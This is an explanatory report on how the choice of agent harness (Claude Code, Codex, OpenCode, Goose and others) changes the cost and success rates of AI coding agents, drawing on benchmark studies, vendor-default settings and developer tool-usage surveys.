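HarnessTax, a study by Melissa Pan and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Arena, directly tested how the harness affects cost. The researchers ran six commercial models and one open-weight model, Kimi K3, in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, a small open-source harness. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), every configuration attempted the same 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, three times each. The researchers used each harness's high-effort setting and stopped attempts after 100 turns. They calculated every cost from one price list, so discounts and subscriptions did not affect the results.

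*The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.540 per solved task in Claude Code and $0.441 in Pi, or 71% less. On SWE-bench Lite, the most expensive harness cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much per attempt as the cheapest, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of attempts in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) attributes the difference in cost partly to the first call, which carried ten times as much context in Claude Code.

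In the 40-call example with Opus 5.5, sending and rereading the first 12,000 tokens accounts for $0.15 of the $1.24 total. In a ten-call task, it would account for $0.08 of $0.29, so benchmarks with short tasks overstate how much a long initial prompt contributes to the cost of long working sessions. On most tasks, a long prompt explains only part of a threefold cost difference, and the rest has to come from causes such as extra calls, longer tool results or poor caching.

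HarnessTax provides much weaker evidence about success rates. Tunguz compared the success rates of every pair of harnesses on each model and benchmark, for a total of 42 comparisons. One difference was significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two. But with 90 attempts per configuration on each benchmark, the study could detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it may have missed smaller ones that would matter to most evaluators.

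Other studies of coding agents also find that costs vary more than success rates. On 100 tasks, Park and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex often cost about twice as much as two simple harnesses they had written, one of which offered only a command shell, but accuracy differed little. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study that found cost differences of up to threefold.

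Vats and Golev report a far larger difference. They ran the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. All three harnesses used nearly the same system prompt, and each attempt had a 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Qwen pass rate | MiniMax pass rate | Qwen tokens per solved task | MiniMax tokens per solved task |
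|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, the harnesses' pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and with only 50 tasks the true difference could be zero. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With both models, when Goose failed, it usually stopped without a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong one or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

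The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's total comes to about 13,500 tokens per task with Qwen, or 750 per turn. A harness has to resend its instructions, the task and the conversation on every turn, which should take far more than that. Goose's total may therefore leave out most of the repeated input, although Vats and Golev argue that the ratio is sound because it rests on the totals that the harnesses report. Yao and colleagues counted about 19,500 tokens per request for Goose on their own tasks, and in their data OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose.

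*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reported incorrect costs in its first version because of a fault in recording token use. Even after the correction, 58 runs had no usage record, and their missing costs could change which of two harnesses was cheaper for Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators should check a harness's own token counts against the provider's bill before reporting a cost difference.

Gundlach and colleagues looked beyond coding and estimated how much of the relationship between price and performance the harness explains. They used HAL's results for 18 models, most of them commercial. The benchmark and cost alone explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a harness built for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of HAL's general-purpose harness at about a hundredth of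 the cost.

These results are hard to apply to a choice between general coding harnesses. Most of HAL's harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so their effect is hard to separate from the benchmark's. Developers may also have tuned each harness to its benchmark's tasks. The comparison also depends on how efficient HAL's general-purpose harness was. For budgeting, the factor of up to about five in HarnessTax is a better guide than a factor of 100.

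### Ten models in seven harnesses

Harness-Bench has the widest grid of models and harnesses, and most of its tasks are not coding tasks. Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data, reviewing expenses against a policy and recovering from a failed process. They also tested seven of the models on another 26 tasks that involved images or other non-text material, bringing the total to 20,454 runs.

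Each task has three to seven parts with fixed weights. A program checks the files and records that the agent leaves behind and adds up the weights of the parts that pass. If the agent discloses sensitive data or breaks another safety rule, the whole task scores zero. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and way of managing context, but every run had the same limit of 150 turns. The table shows each model's average score on the general tasks across the seven harnesses, its best and worst harness, and the gap between those two, calculated before rounding. The last column shows the gap without Nanobot.

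| Model | Average | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap | Gap without Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | OpenClaw (73.1) | Nanobot (66.5) | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | Goose (69.9) | Codex (64.8) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | Goose (69.6) | Nanobot (64.2) | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | Claude Code (69.5) | Nanobot (64.5) | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | OpenCode (70.3) | Nanobot (61.8) | 8.5 | 4.1 |
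| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | Codex (69.5) | OpenClaw (64.3) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.0 | OpenCode (69.5) | Claude Code (60.0) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | Codex (68.3) | Nanobot (60.9) | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | Hermes (59.6) | Nanobot (52.2) | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | OpenCode (65.1) | Goose (25.9) | 39.2 | 39.2 |

No harness was best for every model. Goose had the highest score with GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra but by far the lowest with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode. Someone who tested Qwen only in Goose would conclude it was a very poor model.

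Part of the gap arose because Qwen kept trying to open files with a "read" tool, which OpenCode offers and Goose doesn't. Other models used Goose's command shell instead. But Yao and colleagues found requests for missing tools on only 33 of the 261 Goose tasks they inspected, so this can't explain most of the gap. In several of the other failures they examined, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the required files. It also made only 8.2 requests per task in Goose, compared with 15.8 in OpenCode.

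The smaller gaps in the table are harder to interpret because each configuration attempted each task only once. Suppose a configuration's score on one task varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 25 points. Its mean over 274 tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would differ by about 4 points by chance. A 5-point gap is only slightly larger.

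However, some of the differences are almost certainly real. Nanobot had the lowest score for six of the ten models, and without it the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink to about 3 points. For those three models, avoiding Nanobot mattered more than choosing the best of the other six harnesses.

Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses. The rank correlation (ρ) between a model's average and its variation was −0.76, where −1 means every better model varied less than every worse one. Some of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because a model that scores far lower in one harness gets both a lower average and a larger variation. Without Qwen, the correlation is −0.67. With nine models, a correlation must be at least about 0.7 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the pattern is plausible but not well established.

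The choice of harness affected how often agents finished a task completely more than it affected their mean scores. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode but only 22.3% in Codex, although its mean scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points. Yao and colleagues chose a separate harness for each model using some of the tasks and tested the choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the full-credit rate by about 2.6 points but hardly changed the mean score. An evaluator should therefore decide whether partly finished work counts before choosing a harness.

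Spending more didn't reliably improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.97 times as much per task in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but earned full credit on 24.8% of tasks in Nanobot and 31.0% in OpenClaw.

The paper's first version, which used 106 tasks and six configurable harnesses, reported a gap of 23.8 points between the best and worst harness across all models. In the revised version, the corresponding gap is 6.6 points, from 59.7 for Nanobot to 66.3 for OpenCode. People still quote the older figure, and *10 Agent Harnesses That Change What the Same Model Can Do* (Korolev, 2026) did so in September.

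### Whether weaker models exaggerate harness effects

Hu and colleagues studied harnesses using only open-weight models, to make their results reproducible and to compare weaker and stronger models of the same family. They ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on three software benchmarks, for 60 combinations. A similar study of GPT or Claude models would be harder to repeat because older commercial models are often unavailable. But a family known for open weights can include models available only as a hosted service, so evaluators should check the licence and download page of each model they choose.

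The main objection to harness studies that use weak models is that these models depend more on a good harness than capable models do. If so, the studies overstate how much harnesses matter to people who use the best models.

On SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix problems in existing software, Hu and colleagues found some support for this. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model but only 2.67 points with the strongest. On their 300 tasks, the lead fell from 18 tasks to 8, and chance could account for much of the change. OpenCode's lead showed no steady trend across the DeepSeek models. It made little difference to the weakest model, helped those in the middle, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

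Data on commercial models suggest the same thing. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) examines tests by Ramp, a financial-software company, which ran models in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Grok 4.7 scored 9.0 to 9.8 points lower in the generic harness. Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model in the comparison, scored 0.4 points lower, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher. But capability alone doesn't explain the losses, because Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points even though its overall capability score is almost the same as that of GPT-6.1 Terra, which lost 9.8.

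In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) tested four models and found that planning features made the weaker ones more accurate but mainly reduced costs for the stronger ones. Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at using a command shell, while the others did well with the shell alone. The shell result suggests that evaluators should identify the specific weakness a harness compensates for, since two models with similar overall scores may not share it.

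Easy tasks can also make strong models look insensitive to the harness. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain had agents build the same web service ten times with added specifications and checks and ten times without them. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) reports that the additions raised a cheap model's successes from three to ten. GPT-6 Sol succeeded all ten times in both conditions, so the additions could not improve its success rate on this task, but they raised its cost per attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68.

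On harder tasks, the pattern can reverse. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode consistently helped only the stronger models on ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended tasks that use existing code repositories. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 7.34 points on the full ProgramBench set, compared with 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that only strong models can use a complex harness well on such tasks, and that developers may have trained recent models heavily on repairs like those in SWE-bench Pro.

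So weaker models don't always exaggerate the effect of a harness, and on some tasks they hide it. An evaluator who wants to apply results from open-weight models to the best commercial ones should run at least one of the commercial models in the same open-source harnesses, on tasks that model sometimes fails. This can show whether the effect disappears or reverses for that model, though one model isn't enough to establish a general trend.

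## Vendor-default configurations and whether the maker's own harness is best

A commercial model tested in an open-source harness might have done better in the one its maker built. The maker can train the model on that harness's tools and adjust the harness to suit the model. If this fit matters a lot, tests in other harnesses understate what the model can do. In direct comparisons, the maker's harness occasionally scores much higher, but the gap between it and a good general-purpose harness is often only a few points or too small to detect.

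### How a model becomes fitted to a harness

Developers often fine-tune coding models on trajectories, step-by-step records of an agent working through tasks in some harness. The model learns to reproduce what the agent wrote at each step, including that harness's tool names and request format. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three resulting weaknesses. The model may write requests that another harness can't parse, perform worse when the conversation history is arranged differently, or depend on signals from the harness for when to check its work and when to stop.

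*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured how much performance such models lose in other harnesses. It compared four fine-tuned open-weight models, and the two models they were fine-tuned from, in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the fine-tuned models, from SWE-Lego and Nebius, had been trained on records from the open-source harness OpenHands.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | OpenHands |
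|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 23.2% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 29.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 44.2% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 52.6% |
| SERA-32B | 33.4% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.8% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 26.8% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 25.2% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 46.0% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 49.7% |

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego scored only 8.4% in OpenCode, which couldn't parse the model's tool requests, so most of the attempts contained no usable action.

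Thangarajah and colleagues blame the fine-tuning, because the original models varied less across harnesses. But the original models also started with lower scores, so they had less room to fall. Qwen3-32B solved 72% fewer tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, a larger relative drop than Nebius's 59%. The fine-tuned models also beat the originals in every harness, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, so most of what they learned carried over, though often in weaker form. Thangarajah and colleagues also took all but one of the OpenHands scores from others' reports and ran the other three harnesses themselves, so differences in setup may explain part of the losses.

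The training method can reduce a model's dependence on the harness it was trained in. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested models on machine-learning tasks in harnesses they had not trained in. In one such harness, a 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on another harness's records produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a version trained by the paper's own method. KAT-Coder's developers varied the harness during training to reduce the same dependence. Varying the training data doesn't always work, since Nex-N1 had trained on records in several formats and still did badly in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

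A model can also fit well with a harness from a different maker. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train an open-weight Qwen model inside other developers' harnesses. The model's score rose from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode.

Less is public about commercial models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) argues that developers increasingly train frontier models inside a coding-agent loop. But such training could teach general tool use without tying a model to one product. It is better documented that developers adjust harnesses to models. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic describes tuning Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.7 in the weeks before the model's release. Only running the same model in both kinds of harness can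 show whether this training and tuning produce a sizeable advantage.

### The same 80 tasks in two harnesses

Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK. Arjmandi also ran both models in deepagents, a general-purpose harness that works with models from many companies. The tasks came from private code repositories and from programming contests held after the models' training cutoffs.

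Arjmandi ran both native pairings once on a pool of 256 tasks and selected 80 for the evaluation. These were the 24 tasks that only one pairing solved, 28 that both solved and 28 that neither solved. Each configuration then attempted all 80 twice.

| Model | Tasks | Native harness | deepagents | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
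| Opus 4.8 | 61 repository | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 contest | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | All 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 repository | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 contest | 100% | 100% | 0 | Not estimated |

Neither model did detectably better in its maker's harness overall. The intervals are wide, though, and both results are compatible with a true native advantage of about 7 points. Tasks on which the two native pairings disagreed made up 30% of the final set but 9% of the original pool, so the averages may not hold for an ordinary mix of tasks.

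With Opus, the native harness did worse on repository tasks but better on contest problems, so the overall result depends on the mix of tasks. Contest problems made up 24% of this set. By these estimates, the native harness would come out ahead if they made up more than about 28%. A team that mostly maintains existing code would therefore reach a different conclusion than one that solves short, self-contained problems.

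Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. Randomly shuffling the "repository" and "contest" labels produces a contrast this large about 0.3% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for other ways of dividing the tasks that might also have produced a striking contrast. The contest group is also small, and GPT-5.5 showed no similar pattern. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing a harness, but it is a good reason to run a new experiment with the groups fixed in advance.

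The comparison also depends on how timeouts are scored. Each attempt had a 20-minute limit, after which the grader tested whatever code the agent had written. With Opus, deepagents ran out of time in 32 of 160 attempts and the native harness in one. Eleven of those 32 attempts still passed. Under the plan written before the experiment, timeouts would have counted as failures. Deepagents would then have had 69 passes instead of 80, and the native harness, with 78, would have led by almost 6 points. For GPT-5.5, the native harness's lead would have grown to about 3 points.

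### METR's comparison on long tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared harnesses using a model's time horizon. The time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness that generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the highest-rated one. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

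A token budget can penalise a harness that uses tokens quickly. METR gave Opus 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 16 million, whichever harness they ran in. Claude Code's results still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR repeated the Claude Code runs with 32 million tokens, but the estimated time horizon barely changed.

Some other choices may have favoured METR's own harnesses. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each vendor's product with the apparently better of its own two harnesses. METR also used the general GPT-5 model rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI specialised for coding, which might have made better use of Codex. Its connections to the vendors' products were also imperfect, and METR had to rescore some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

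The vendors' harnesses are also built for conversation with a user, and these tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR thinks extra instructions, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve the results. An evaluator who adds them measures something closer to the model's limit but is no longer testing the product as shipped.

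### The CORE-Bench reversal

CORE-Bench Hard, the paper-reproduction benchmark, provides the most striking evidence for native harnesses. The HAL team had run many models on it in CORE-Agent, a harness built for the benchmark. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted runs in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78%. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the Claude Code run also cost about half as much, before any discount for cached input.

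The team then checked the failures by hand. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks and that a ninth task was impossible because its data had gone offline. The corrections raised the Claude Code score from 78% to 95%. The fair measure of the harness's effect is the 36-point gap between the original 42% and 78%, because the 95% also reflects the new grading.

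Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later repaired the benchmark, replaced some of its tasks and ran newer models on it (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). The table shows how many tasks each model solved in its maker's harness and in CORE-Agent.

| Model | Benchmark | Maker's harness | CORE-Agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Original, 45 tasks | 19 | 23 | −8.9 |
| Sonnet 4 | Original, 45 tasks | 21 | 15 | +13.3 |
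| Sonnet 4.5 | Original, 45 tasks | 28 | 20 | +17.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | Original, 45 tasks | 35 | 19 | +35.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | Repaired, 39 tasks | 35 | 32 | +7.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Repaired, 39 tasks | 36 | 39 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | Repaired, 39 tasks | 37 | 20 | +43.6 |

On the repaired benchmark, Opus 4.5's 36-point gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent shrank to three tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. It is unclear why the gap shrank so much, because the tasks and grading had changed, and Opus 4.5 had extended reasoning on in Claude Code but off in CORE-Agent.

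The HAL team had suggested two explanations for the original gap. Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Neither explanation fits easily with the result for Opus 4.6, a newer model that solved every task when run in CORE-Agent.

GPT-5.4's large gap is better understood. In Nadgir and colleagues' logs, the model took answers from images of figures in 56% of its attempts in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the models they tested, agents that did this after abandoning the paper's code were right only about half the time. Much of the gap therefore reflects a poor match between GPT-5.4 and CORE-Agent. The model did far better in OpenCode, another outside harness. At high effort, it solved 33 tasks there and 38 in Codex. That 13-point lead is a more realistic estimate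 of the native advantage on this benchmark, although it comes from a difference of five tasks.

### Comparisons with stronger outside harnesses

Other studies suggest that a maker's own harness can look better mainly because it is being compared with a rival company's. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 AI research tasks, three times each, in Claude Code, their own makers' harnesses and OpenCode. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher in Codex than in Claude Code, and Kimi averaged 5.5 points higher in its own harness. OpenCode, a neutral harness, improved on Claude Code by nearly as much (1.4 and 4.6 points), so the makers' own harnesses beat it by less than a point.

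Models also score slightly higher on coding tasks in their makers' harnesses. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs in two deliberately obscure languages. In each language, they solved one or two fewer of 80 problems in OpenCode than in their makers' harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 95.1% of 391 ordinary software-repair tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Scores this high leave little room for a larger difference.

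There are exceptions in both directions. Three models in Ramp's tests did much worse outside their makers' harnesses, while Opus 5.5 did better outside its maker's harness. None of the three GPT-5.6 models in Yao and colleagues' grid scored highest in Codex. Outside coding, *DAR* (2026) found that the third-party harness Terminus-KIRA was the strongest for frontier models on legal and other rule-based reasoning, ahead of Claude Code and Codex. An evaluator can't assume that the native harness is best for a given model, or that its advantage is negligible.

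### What "default" leaves open

A vendor-default configuration is supposed to match what users get, but the vendor can change its defaults at any time. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning periods made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. The change did not affect the API, which other harnesses use to reach the same models. Someone who compared Claude Code with another harness during those weeks could have attributed the effect of the lower effort setting to the harness itself.

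Default effort settings also differ between vendors. *Skill Roulette* (2026) reports that on October 10, 2026, the default was medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code but low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. Effort can affect cost much more than success. On a Snorkel AI leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 32 of 196 coding steps at extra-high effort, at $3.87 per step, and 29 at medium effort, at $1.33 per step. The two runs used different Codex versions, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

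A product that normally stops to ask for approval can't run unattended with its default settings. Arjmandi switched off the vendors' approval and sandboxing features and contained each agent in a separate virtual machine instead. This was sensible for an unattended test, but the results can't show how often the shipped permission system would have blocked a useful action. Evaluators should list any such changes wherever they report using "default settings".

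Even a small edit to the system prompt can lower performance. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had tested the line internally for weeks and found no harm. After users complained about quality, it ran a broader set of tests. On one of them, the line lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

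Some faults affect users without appearing in benchmarks. Between March 26 and April 10, a bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A benchmark that runs each task without pauses would never have triggered it.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a harness changes between releases. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source harness, with one Qwen model running on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 attempts in total.

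The releases solved between 23% and 39% of tasks, with no significant trend over time, and one of the earliest had the highest score. But token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Version 0.1.5, released one day after version 0.1.4, solved the same share of tasks but used 52% more tokens.

The 16-point range in success rates probably exaggerates the real differences. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. At that rate, rerun noise alone gives a release's average over 100 attempts a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If all 35 releases were equally good, the highest and lowest success rates would still differ by about 10 points on average. Some releases probably were better than others, but we can't reliably tell which from these data.

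Harness versions can therefore affect a comparison even when the model stays fixed, and the effect is more visible in cost. Most command-line coding agents update themselves or prompt users to update, so the version can change during an evaluation that lasts several days. Evaluators should install a specific version and turn off automatic updates before the first run. If they return to the product months later, they should rerun the old version alongside the new one, or they won't know whether the model or the harness caused a change in results.

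### When to include a native pairing

The set should include a model in its maker's own harness whenever the claim is about a product that people use. A company deciding whether to buy Claude Code needs to know how Claude Code performs, even if the same model scores higher in mini-SWE-agent. The evaluator should keep the shipped effort setting and prompt, although changing them might raise the score.

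The maker's own harness is also useful as a check on an outside harness. If a model does much worse in the outside harness, the evaluator should look for unreadable tool requests, missing tools and early stops before concluding that the model is weak. GPT-5.4, for example, did much worse in CORE-Agent than in Codex, and an evaluator who ran it only in CORE-Agent would have thought it was a poor model. A few dozen tasks, rather than the full set, are enough to reveal a gap that large.

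Evaluators trying to find the most a model can do may freely adjust its maker's harness, but they should report those results separately from results with the shipped version.

Evaluators should still rank models on harnesses that all the models share, and report native results beside the ranking. If the budget doesn't cover both and the short check finds no large gap, they can skip the full native runs.

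## Developer-tool configurations and what users run

A vendor-default configuration represents a product as someone first installs it. Developers then choose a model, add instructions and plugins, and correct the agent while it works. To test agents as people use them, an evaluator needs to know which tools are popular and how much of the everyday setup a benchmark can reproduce.

### Which tools developers use

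In early 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, asked its readers which AI tools they used at work. According to *Skill Roulette*, 906 of them replied. Claude Code was the most-used tool, having overtaken GitHub Copilot within eight months of its release, and Codex had reached 60% of Cursor's usage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) explains that all the respondents were subscribers. On the survey form, the newsletter promised them a detailed report in return. People who subscribe to such a newsletter and want a report on AI tools probably adopt new ones earlier than most.

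A bigger survey from the same winter fits that suspicion. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, surveyed more than 10,000 developers in January and found Copilot well ahead of Claude Code. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the order had reversed by JetBrains' next survey, of more than 15,000 developers between May and July. The table shows the share of developers who used each tool at work.

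| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

OpenCode had reached 7% by the summer. JetBrains, which sells competing agents, weighted the summer results by respondents' familiarity with its products because its own customers may be more likely to answer its surveys. It also weighted them by region, employment status and programming language.

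Usage in some countries differs from the worldwide figures. Claude Code's share was 47% in the United States, and Antigravity's was 15% in India. Tool use also varies with company size. COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot*, a second-hand account of the newsletter survey, reports that 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code, while 56% of those at companies with over 10,000 employees used Copilot.

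Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) ranks Copilot first even in late April, with 65% to Claude Code's 50%. That survey had only 1,100 respondents, and its question was about preferred single-agent tools, so its percentages aren't comparable with those from JetBrains.

Records of what agents do have different biases. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, cites a dataset of public code edits from April to October 2025. It contains 1.07 million edits by Claude Code, 670,000 by Codex and 186,000 by Cursor. Codex made 3.6 times as many edits as Cursor, yet Cursor had six times as many users as Codex in JetBrains' January survey. The dataset includes only edits publicly credited to an agent, so it excludes private code and probably many changes that people made in Cursor and saved under their own names.

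Model marketplaces such as OpenRouter rank models and apps by the tokens they process. These rankings omit people who pay a vendor directly, including subscribers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis notes on its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page that many users of coding agents have subscriptions, so the omission is large for these tools. Ranking by tokens also favours wasteful harnesses. Tunguz reports in *Aftermarket Harnesses* that input makes up 86–98% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so if two tools have the same number of users and one resends three times as much text, it will rank far higher.

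Claude Code clearly belongs in a set meant to represent current coding practice. The ranking of Copilot, Codex and Cursor depends on whom the survey asked and when. Most of these figures cover only the tool, so the evaluator still has to choose a model, version and effort setting. The tool's defaults are a reasonable guess if there is no better evidence. Open-weight models are a common second choice. In *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, 45% of respondents used them, and over 90% of those respondents also used closed models.

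### What an unattended benchmark leaves out

Most developers seem to add little to their tools, though they could add a great deal. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) searched 32,564 open-source projects for files that configure Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Gemini or Codex, and found them in 2,853. The most common were context files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md; several tools can read AGENTS.md.

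Depending on the tool, between 61.5% and 100% of the configured projects had a context file, usually only one. Cursor's users often added rules (72.8%), and Gemini's often added settings (62.3%). Apart from Codex, whose sample was too small, no other kind of addition appeared in more than 20% of any tool's projects. An evaluator who wants a typical outer harness could therefore start with the shipped product and one short instruction file. The study couldn't detect settings that developers keep on their own machines, so real setups may be somewhat more customized.

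Leaving out the instruction file may affect running time and token use more than task completion. Galster and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which agents with an AGENTS.md file took less time and used fewer tokens, but completed about as many tasks as agents without one.

An unattended benchmark changes other parts of the product as well.

| Part of everyday use | What usually happens in an unattended benchmark |
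|---|---|
| Choosing among models | The evaluator fixes one model for the whole run |
| Automatic routing between models | The evaluator excludes it or reports it separately |
| Project instruction files | Absent, unless the task's own files include them |
| Plugins and outside services | Absent or switched off |
| Permission prompts | The evaluator approves actions in advance |
| A person who corrects the agent | Absent |

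The last two rows matter most. In Stack Overflow's survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience with its coding agent Devin, models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, so people have to intervene. A developer might correct a wrong assumption on the third turn, whereas in a benchmark the agent would keep acting on it until the end and fail.

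Scores from unattended runs can therefore understate what a developer and an agent achieve together. They can also favour the wrong agent, because one that asks a useful question about unclear instructions gets no answer, while one that guesses may happen to be right. An evaluator can reduce this problem by preparing a fixed reply to every question, or by watching developers use the leading candidates on a few tasks.

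### Hidden prompts, updates and routers

The vendor of a closed tool can change what the evaluator is testing, sometimes invisibly. The system prompt may be hidden, and the tool may change it when the model changes, as Codex can. Comparing two models in the same tool's menu is still valid for a team choosing between those options, but it is weaker evidence about the models themselves.

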